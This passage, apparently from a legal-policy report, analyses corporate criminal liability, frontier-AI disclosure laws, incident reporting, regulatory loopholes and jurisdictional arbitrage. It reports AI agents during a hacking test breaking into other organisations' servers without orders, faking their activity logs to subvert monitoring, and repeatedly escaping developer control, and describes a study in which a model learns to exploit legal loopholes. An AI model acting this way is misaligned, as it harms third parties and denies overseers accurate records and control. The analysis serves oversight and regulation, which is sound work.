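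But the developer in the example would not be convicted under section 250, which applies when a senior manager commits an offence, because this manager did not have the required knowledge. There is no obvious way under the section to add the researcher's knowledge to hers. A company in which bad news never reaches senior managers could therefore be safer from conviction than one in which it does, unless the ignorance is deliberate. Courts have not yet considered any of this, because prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version when the extension took effect.

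### Where a frontier developer does not fit

All these rules start from a human being's wrongdoing or knowledge. When an AI agent chooses to break into a server, its choice does not count as an employee's, because the law treats the agent as an instrument. The agent's "knowledge" is also hard to use against the company, even when it is written down, as it was in the agents' messages in the Hugging Face incident. The instruction in the bank's case covered what employees knew, which does not include a message that no employee has read. As developers use AI systems to do more of their monitoring, their records may contain clear warnings that no human has seen. A prosecutor would then have to argue that leaving the warnings unread was itself indifference or wilful blindness.

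A developer's legal structure can divide responsibility further. OpenAI, for example, runs its business through a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose), and a non-profit foundation controls that corporation. The two are separate legal persons, so if a safety committee at the foundation learns of a danger while the corporation's staff run the test, the prosecutor has to show that the committee's members were also acting for the corporation. This is easier if directors sit on both boards. The British definition of a senior manager also helps, because it depends on who actually runs the activity.

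### Punishing the failure to prevent a crime

A failure-to-prevent offence avoids most of these problems. The company is guilty if someone working for it commits a specified crime, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. Prosecutors do not have to prove what any manager knew. Britain introduced the first such offence for bribery in 2010 and another for helping people evade tax in 2017. The version for fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, carries unlimited fines, according to Slaughter and May's *Corporate criminal liability*. It applies only to larger companies and only when the fraudster meant to benefit the company or its clients.

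Under such an offence, the broken communication between the researcher and the manager would count against the developer, because a company would struggle to argue that its procedures were reasonable if warnings about a model did not reach the person approving tests of it.

However, the existing offences would not apply to the example, because they cover only particular financial crimes and require a person to have committed one. A legislature would have to write a new offence based on what the AI system does, such as accessing a computer in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer standard in the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act comes close because it punishes a failure to implement reasonable safeguards. But from the available summary of the bill, it seems the prosecutor must prove that safeguards were lacking, whereas a British company must prove that its procedures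 were good enough. The difference matters when the developer holds most of the evidence.

The table shows the likely verdicts on the company in the example, and what would change if the researcher had warned the manager and she had gone ahead anyway.

| Rule | Neither knew what the other knew | The manager ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Possibly guilty | Guilty without needing the doctrine |
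| Directing mind | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she ranks near the board |
| Senior manager | Not guilty | Guilty if she is senior enough |
| Failure to prevent, if extended to AI agents | Guilty unless its procedures were reasonable | The same, with a weaker defence |

The main objection to a failure-to-prevent offence for AI is that nobody yet agrees on what counts as reasonable procedures for a frontier model. A court might defer to industry practice, which the developers set. Abbott and Sarch, whose work Huq surveys, propose instead placing duties on designated "Responsible Persons", with criminal liability for negligent or reckless breaches. Prosecutors would then have a named person to investigate. The American responsible corporate officer doctrine has a somewhat similar effect for executives in a few industries.

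### Settlements and the Boeing case

Even a prosecutor with a strong case against a company may prefer to settle. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it later if the company pays and reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to file the charge as long as the company keeps its promises. Both bring in money and commitments without the risk of an acquittal. Whether these agreements deter misconduct depends on what happens when a company breaks its promises, and Boeing's case is a test of this.

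Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the plane's flight-control software. The charge attributed the employees' conduct to the company, as American law allows, and did not depend on what Boeing's board knew. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department deferred the prosecution.

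Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. That May, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The breach exposed Boeing to prosecution, and it agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

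After a change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

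Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Any trial carries that risk, but few prosecutors start with a defendant that has already admitted responsibility and offered to plead guilty. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Other families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that Boeing's breach had made their challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims'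 Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had ruled in 2023 that their challenge was premature. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

After breaching its first agreement, Boeing had to commit another $1.1 billion under a new one in 2025. The Fifth Circuit noted that the 2025 agreement relied on the penalty calculations from 2021, and the new fine of $243.6 million equaled the one Boeing had already paid, so the breach doubled its total fine. But much of the $1.1 billion was for improving Boeing's own operations, and the company avoided a conviction. A frontier developer that signed a similar agreement could reasonably expect another negotiation if it broke the terms. The agreement would be a better deterrent if it gave an independent monitor access to the developer's test logs and fixed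 the penalty for a breach in advance, though prosecutors would still have to be willing to collect it.

British prosecutors may not be able to offer a deferred prosecution agreement. These agreements remain largely confined to economic crimes, because Parliament did not widen the list of eligible offences when it passed section 250. For an offence such as hacking, prosecutors would probably have to either take the developer to trial or do nothing. Slaughter and May think this could make some of them more cautious about prosecuting companies at all.

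## What frontier AI laws cover and what regulators can find out

The rules on corporate guilt matter only once a developer has broken a law and someone outside the company has found out. Both conditions are often unmet for frontier AI, because the new laws mostly require developers to describe how they manage risks, and regulators get most of their evidence from those developers.

### Duties to disclose and duties to hold back

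The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new model they release, summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. The bill also does not directly forbid building or running a dangerous model.

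The act comes closest by requiring a developer to follow its own framework. If a developer has promised not to run a model that can hack above a certain level, running one is a violation. But the developer chose the level, and it can rewrite the promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It also has a reason to avoid precise promises, because the Attorney General, who alone may sue for the penalty, can prove a breach of them more easily than of vague ones. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenues of $400 million must report incidents too, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

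The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced this version with one much closer to California's law, without the ban. The act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general enforces the act through lawsuits.

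Illinois modelled its SB 315 largely on these two laws but became the first state to also require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit examines whether the developer complied with the act, so a developer that followed a weak framework could still pass.

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the danger itself. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and the European Commission enforces this through its AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply, but its signatories define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

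| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the regulator can request documents |

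On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so nobody can sue a company just for ignoring it. A company that falsely claimed to have appointed an auditor might still be liable for deceiving the public.

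### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the July break-in at Hugging Face against that definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so these three did not apply.

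The fourth category has three elements. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Second, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Third, the way it did so must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the first, because nobody yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They thought the second was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. They considered the third the hardest to satisfy.

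On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That is a fairly clear case of deception that subverts monitoring, so the first element now looks stronger than it did when Snow spoke. The third element is still doubtful. OpenAI could argue that stealing test data is far from causing 50 deaths, and the state could reply that hundreds of agents co-operating in an attack nobody ordered is the kind of evidence the category was meant to cover.

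Regulators learn little even from a reportable incident. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena also find the definition circular. Officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk until they have the details, but the developer must provide them only if the incident qualifies.

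### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that built it. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones and give them access to private code and servers. A company's most capable model may therefore also be its least restricted and least visible to outsiders.

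In California and New York, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither statute defines "extensively". OpenAI could argue that a hacking test lasting a few days was not extensive use. The EU act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU for its own use, but excludes research and testing before that point. A European developer's hacking test of a new model might therefore fall outside the act, but the act would probably cover using the same model to write code for the company's engineers.

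**Point-in-time checks.** SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily throughout February. Each change is minor, but by March the assessment no longer describes the current model. Testing can involve even larger changes. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so an assessment of the model with its classifiers on would have been a poor guide to the system that attacked Hugging Face. The attack was also over within days, too soon for a quarterly summary to have given any warning.

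Users, researchers and journalists can gather evidence about a public model, but an internal model usually leaves no such evidence unless it breaks into somebody else's computers. Regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying test data, and California has no way to check them independently. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Act would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, although the register will not show which models they run internally.

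These gaps are hard to close without creating others. A law could apply whenever a model has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. That rule would fit the July test well, but the regulator would usually have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it applied. A law could instead apply once a model has used a set total amount of computing power. That would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Developers also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Kwon and Casper note that other industries reconcile this interest with oversight. Nuclear plants, for instance, have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

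### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the deterrence condition p × S > G, the probability p includes the chance that the authorities discover the violation and trace it to the right company. The Hugging Face incident shows that the first can happen without the second. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion, but the public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI said so five days later. In a letter to OpenAI, several states cited a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the intrusion for a week (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

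Most of the other incidents of 2026 became known because developers searched their own records and published what they found. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. In one exception, Mission Local reports that Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the complaint says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint says OpenAI otherwise answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. No court has tested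 these claims, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

None of this gives a value for p, because nobody knows how many incidents are undiscovered. But the known cases probably make detection look more effective than it is, since a break-in at another company, unlike a concealed test result, has a victim who might notice it.

Outside investigators can help, but the developer sets the terms. Mission Local says the investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July (longer than the week Fortune reported), although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator would need to know both to decide whether OpenAI had been reckless.

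### Employees and auditors

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Of these, whistleblowers are the most likely to know what happens inside a developer. SB 53 forbids retaliation against an employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

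But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming log, may not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone who reported a break-in like July's, which the state considers not reportable, would have to rely on the second ground. California's general whistleblower law may help other employees, since it protects those who report a breach of any law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper.

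Auditors can find problems without an employee brave enough to report them. They can compare the safety report with the logs, and they can visit when nothing seems wrong. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts only in 2028. Auditors may also be reluctant to upset a developer that chooses and pays them, a familiar problem in financial auditing. And an annual audit depends heavily on what the developer recorded during the rest of the year.

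### When punishment discourages disclosure

If the state learns about incidents mainly from developers, heavier punishment can reduce the number it hears about. Suppose that a developer discovers an incident for which it would owe a penalty H. If it discloses the incident, it pays H for certain. If it conceals the incident, outsiders find out with probability q, and it then pays H plus a further penalty C for the concealment. A developer that cares only about the average cost discloses when

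H < q(H + C), which is the same as C > H(1 − q)/q.

When q is 10%, C must be more than nine times H. A legislature that doubles the punishment for incidents but leaves the punishment for concealment unchanged therefore makes concealment more attractive. It can avoid this by punishing concealment much more heavily, reducing the penalty for companies that come forward, or raising q with audits and whistleblowers.

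NPR reports that California's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a rival might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer saying less. But the state is also suing over alleged concealment, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the investigation. The lesson developers take from the case may depend on whether the claims based on disclosures or those about concealment lead to heavier penalties for OpenAI.

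A developer can also reduce what it has to report by looking less closely for risks and incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the internal-use summaries cover "any assessment" of risk, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for risk assessments to remove this incentive. They would also let companies pool their reports anonymously, so that the company that looks hardest for problems is not put at a disadvantage.

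### Thresholds and loopholes

Numerical thresholds make it easy to tell who must comply, but companies can also use them to work out how to avoid being covered. In 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips exchange data. Nvidia then designed versions for China that fell below the limit, and the government tightened the rule in 2023.

SB 53 blocks some obvious ways of staying under its thresholds. Splitting training into stages does not work, because later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, and neither does moving revenue into a sister company, because affiliates' revenues count towards the $500 million. But the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a start-up with billions in investment and no sales is not "large". The definition of a frontier model also does not mention the computing power used to generate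 training data. A developer might therefore stay under the threshold by using a lot of computing power to have one model write examples, then training a second, more efficient model on them.

AI systems may make such gaps easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 32 simulated environments from real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed. They removed the corrections and trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by rewarding it for plans that scored well under the original rules. They did not tell it to look for loopholes. A second AI system translated each plan into actions and calculated the result. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

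In the environment for airline tickets, the model was rewarded for reaching a destination cheaply. Among other things, it proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city.

Across the 32 environments, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the historical corrections, and 90.85% of the loophole strategies it found matched a real one. Four other open models trained the same way matched between 46% and 52% of the corrections. Making the simulated penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. Larger sanctions are a poor remedy for loopholes in real law too, since the conduct is formally legal. Adding rules to the simulation was often a poor remedy as well, because the model kept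 the same basic strategy and adapted it to the new wording.

The headline figure makes the evidence about training look stronger than it is. Sampling many plans from the same model without further training found 53.75% of the loopholes. In 40 further environments with invented loopholes, the trained model found about 52% and did not beat the best of the simpler methods. The model may also have remembered some of the historical loopholes, which were public knowledge. The scores rely on an AI judge, although it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled comparisons. Liu and colleagues present the result as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real damage, and they did not test the leading commercial models. Still, a frontier developer has much stronger models than Qwen3-30B-A3B and can search for loopholes in private. A legislature could run the same search on a draft bill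 before passing it.

### Precise rules or broad standards

A precise rule, such as a limit of 10^26 operations, settles in advance what is legal, while a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Standards are harder to evade because a company cannot know exactly how little it can get away with. That uncertainty also makes them harder to obey in good faith. Standards take longer to enforce and depend on judges who understand the technology.

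California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident precisely, and according to a state official, that definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General sued OpenAI, reportedly for public nuisance and unfair competition, which are broad and much older grounds. The lawsuit can address conduct that SB 53's drafters did not foresee, but OpenAI can fairly say that no statute specified how securely it had to isolate a test.

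A law can also combine fixed rules with broader standards. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is similarly capable, so developers gain less by training just under it. For incident reports, a legislature could list events that a developer must always report and add a general duty to report anything that reveals a serious failure of control.

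The rules also need updating as models change. New York's new office can do this by regulation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027 to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the legislature has to pass them. OpenAI has asked for a tougher version of SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

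## Moving AI development to a more permissive jurisdiction

A developer that cannot find a loophole in a law may turn to jurisdictional arbitrage, which means locating an activity, a company or a product where a stricter law does not apply. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a country with laxer rules. He gives no data on how often this happens, and moving is harder for some developers than for others.

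### What a law can attach to

Every law needs some connection to the conduct it governs. For a law on AI development, that connection can be where the model is trained, where the company is based, which market it serves or where harm occurs.

| The law attaches to | How a developer avoids it | What avoiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Trains in a foreign data centre, its own or a rented one | Little, if enough chips are available there |
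| Company's seat | Incorporates elsewhere, or puts the model in a foreign affiliate | Legal and tax costs, and perhaps some investors |
| Market served | Withholds the product from that market | The revenue from that market |
| Place of harm | Has no reliable way to avoid it | Not applicable |

The place of training is the easiest to change, because researchers in London can train a model on rented computers abroad. Changing the company's seat takes more paperwork. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compares such arrangements to offshore finance. In his example, a Bermuda holding company licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre on data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey.

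Nussbaum also points to ships, many of which sail under the flags of Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules. He argues that if the owners of such large and visible objects can do this, the owners of software should find it easier. But shipowners have not escaped regulation completely, because their ships must enter ports to earn money, and countries can inspect and detain foreign ships in their ports.

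The EU AI Act similarly relies on market access. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. It also covers AI systems abroad if their output is used in the EU, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by screening European job applicants on a foreign server. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market, so an American developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its American offices has no such duties.

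A developer can also withhold a product from a jurisdiction. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its 2024 Llama 3.2 release gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, but it could not stop someone in Paris from finding a copy of the weights. A state therefore has little it can block once a developer abroad has published a model's weights. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but the order could not remove DeepSeek's models from computers that already held them.

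A developer that moves abroad still does not fully control where its models cause harm. A weapon made with a model's help can kill people in a country where the developer never sold anything. Reuters reportedly traced the hijacking of a German website to OpenAI's agents, which could give German authorities a basis for applying German law. However, a state can usually claim jurisdiction on this basis only after the damage is done, and it must still collect any penalty from a company abroad.

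### Getty Images v Stability AI

English judges considered the training of AI models abroad in a copyright case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright is territorial, so copying a picture in another country does not infringe British copyright. Stability conceded that it had used at least some of Getty's pictures but argued that it had copied them outside Britain.

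Stability was registered in the United Kingdom and employed developers there. Getty asked the court to infer from such facts that some of the copying had happened there too. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Stability's law firm Bird & Bird, this inference survived a 2023 attempt to end the claim before trial. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add 28 pages of detail about where the work took place. The judge agreed with Stability that the change came very late and that allowing all of it would be unfair.

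At trial, Stability's witnesses said that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the United Kingdom. Stability had kept limited records, which made it hard to work out what had happened where, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing arguments. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom.

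Getty still had a second argument, which relied on a British rule against one kind of arbitrage. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, as with a pirated film copied onto discs abroad. Getty argued that the model's weights were also an infringing copy, because making them had required copying its pictures.

The judge accepted that an electronic file could be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, which the weights never had. One expert said that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights for early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes. Getty's barrister stressed the need to stop companies copying abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant the provision to cover a model that was not itself a copy.

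She also said that, if she were wrong, downloading the weights to a computer in the United Kingdom would count as importing them. There may have been millions of such downloads. Using DreamStudio, Stability's online service, would not count, because the model stayed on foreign servers. Under an import rule like this one, a developer that publishes its weights is more exposed to liability than one that sells access from abroad, as most frontier developers do.

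Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty watermarks for British users, and that claim did not depend on where the model was trained.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court ruling of 16 December, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import question but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She dismissed the training claim, but insisted that the order show Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Before the appeal, *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025) concluded that companies training abroad faced "little legal threat" in the United Kingdom.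 That remains the position unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the judge.

Getty has also sued Stability for copyright infringement in the United States, where most of the training took place. But a developer could choose a country with no relevant law, and the failed claim shows how hard it may be to prove that the developer trained its model anywhere else. A legislature could avoid this problem by making the sale of a model conditional on safety tests, wherever the developer trained it. The EU similarly requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the AI Act's preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere.

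### Regulation as a game

Developers may respond when a government extends its law abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the regulation of AI as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates this or strengthens enforcement, for example by applying its law to foreign conduct that has effects at home. Companies can then leave the market.

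Whether a developer gains by moving depends on how likely the government is to respond by extending its law. Suppose a market is worth $100 million to a developer, complying with the law costs $30 million, and evading it by moving training abroad costs $5 million. Compliance leaves the developer with $70 million. Evasion leaves it with $95 million if the government tolerates the move, and $65 million if the government extends its law and the developer has to comply anyway. If *r* is the probability that the government extends its law, evasion is worth 95 − 30*r* million dollars on average, which is more than compliance is worth unless *r* is above about 83%.

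The threat is weak because a developer that is caught only has to do what it should have done earlier. If it also had to pay a $30 million penalty for the period of evasion, evasion would be worth 95 − 60*r*, and a probability above about 42% would deter it. If complying cost $120 million, the developer would never comply, because leaving the market would be better for it.

Within a single country, Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

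- The government does not regulate.
- Companies comply and adapt their products.
- Some companies comply while others evade.
- Some companies leave the market.

When a developer withdraws a model from a country, the country's citizens lose access to the technology but are protected from many consumer harms, such as those caused by a biased recruitment tool. Withdrawal protects them much less from catastrophic risk, because someone elsewhere could still use a dangerous model to help start a pandemic that reaches them.

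The model has four possible global outcomes when many countries play the game at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may harmonise their rules. One powerful market may in effect set the rule for everyone, which is known as the Brussels effect. Or countries may insist so strongly on their own rules that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

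Governments therefore face what *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Tolerating foreign rules lets companies choose the weakest, while strictly enforcing national rules divides the market and makes AI more expensive to build. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and co-operate where they benefit from it. They think global harmonisation and a Brussels effect are unlikely in the short to medium term.

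The model does not assign probabilities to these outcomes, and its American examples date from 2025. It also treats companies mainly as sellers, but a developer that cares more about being first to build superintelligence than about this year's sales would worry less about losing a market.

### What happened with export controls

American export controls on AI chips are a useful test because companies have had strong reasons to get around them. In 2022, Nvidia avoided the controls' limit of 600 gigabytes of data exchanged per second by designing the A800, a version of its A100 chip for China that exchanged 400 gigabytes per second but calculated just as fast. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

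The tighter 2023 rule replaced the limit on data exchange with limits based on computing performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory, useful for running a finished model. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented within months. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government was relaxing the controls by then, so the later sales are not evidence of evasion.

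**Renting chips abroad.** Export controls apply to shipments of chips, and the United States has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export. Chinese companies have therefore been able to use chips they could not import by renting them in data centres in countries such as Indonesia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have limited the number of chips that many of those countries could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of it took effect. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

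The controls had an effect. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the government took about a year to respond to Nvidia's first redesigned chips. A safety law that applied only to training within a country's borders would have the same gap as the chip rules, because a developer could rent computers abroad. Governments might close this gap by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, or by signing a treaty to monitor computing power.

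### Choosing a law within the United States

Moving from California to Texas is much easier than moving abroad. The developer keeps its currency, its access to chips and most of its investors, and its staff do not need visas. Nussbaum notes that American states already compete this way, with Delaware attracting companies and South Dakota attracting trusts.

But a developer that leaves a state may still be subject to its law. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. The Supreme Court has also given states some freedom to regulate the sale of goods produced elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised nearly all of those pigs in other states. California could use the same reasoning to defend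 safety conditions on selling a model trained in Texas. It would have more difficulty regulating a model that a Texas company used only internally.

Developers would not have to move if federal law pre-empted (overrode) the state laws. A provision in the federal budget bill of 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft pre-emption legislation for Congress. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place.

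Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could help enforcement if the federal law is strong, because a developer would have no permissive state to move to. A weak federal law could harm enforcement by removing the stricter state laws and putting little in their place.

### A race to the bottom or a Brussels effect

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. Lancieri and colleagues see signs of this in President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which cleared the way for undoing the previous administration's AI safety measures. They also argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, weakening the enforcement of EU privacy law. New York also dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. But none of these examples shows that a frontier developer moved, or that a government weakened a law because a developer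 was about to move. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how likely they are to leave, since the threat can influence legislators even if moving would be too expensive.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. On her account, the effect requires a large market whose government has strict rules and can enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for the strict market. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

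AI only partly fits this description. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, so a rule about training or testing could affect the model everywhere. Rules about the finished service are easier to confine to one region, because a company can switch a feature off for European users. Companies can also delay or withhold products, as Apple and Meta did with some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after the privacy regulator intervened, it restored the service about four weeks later with changes the regulator had wanted.

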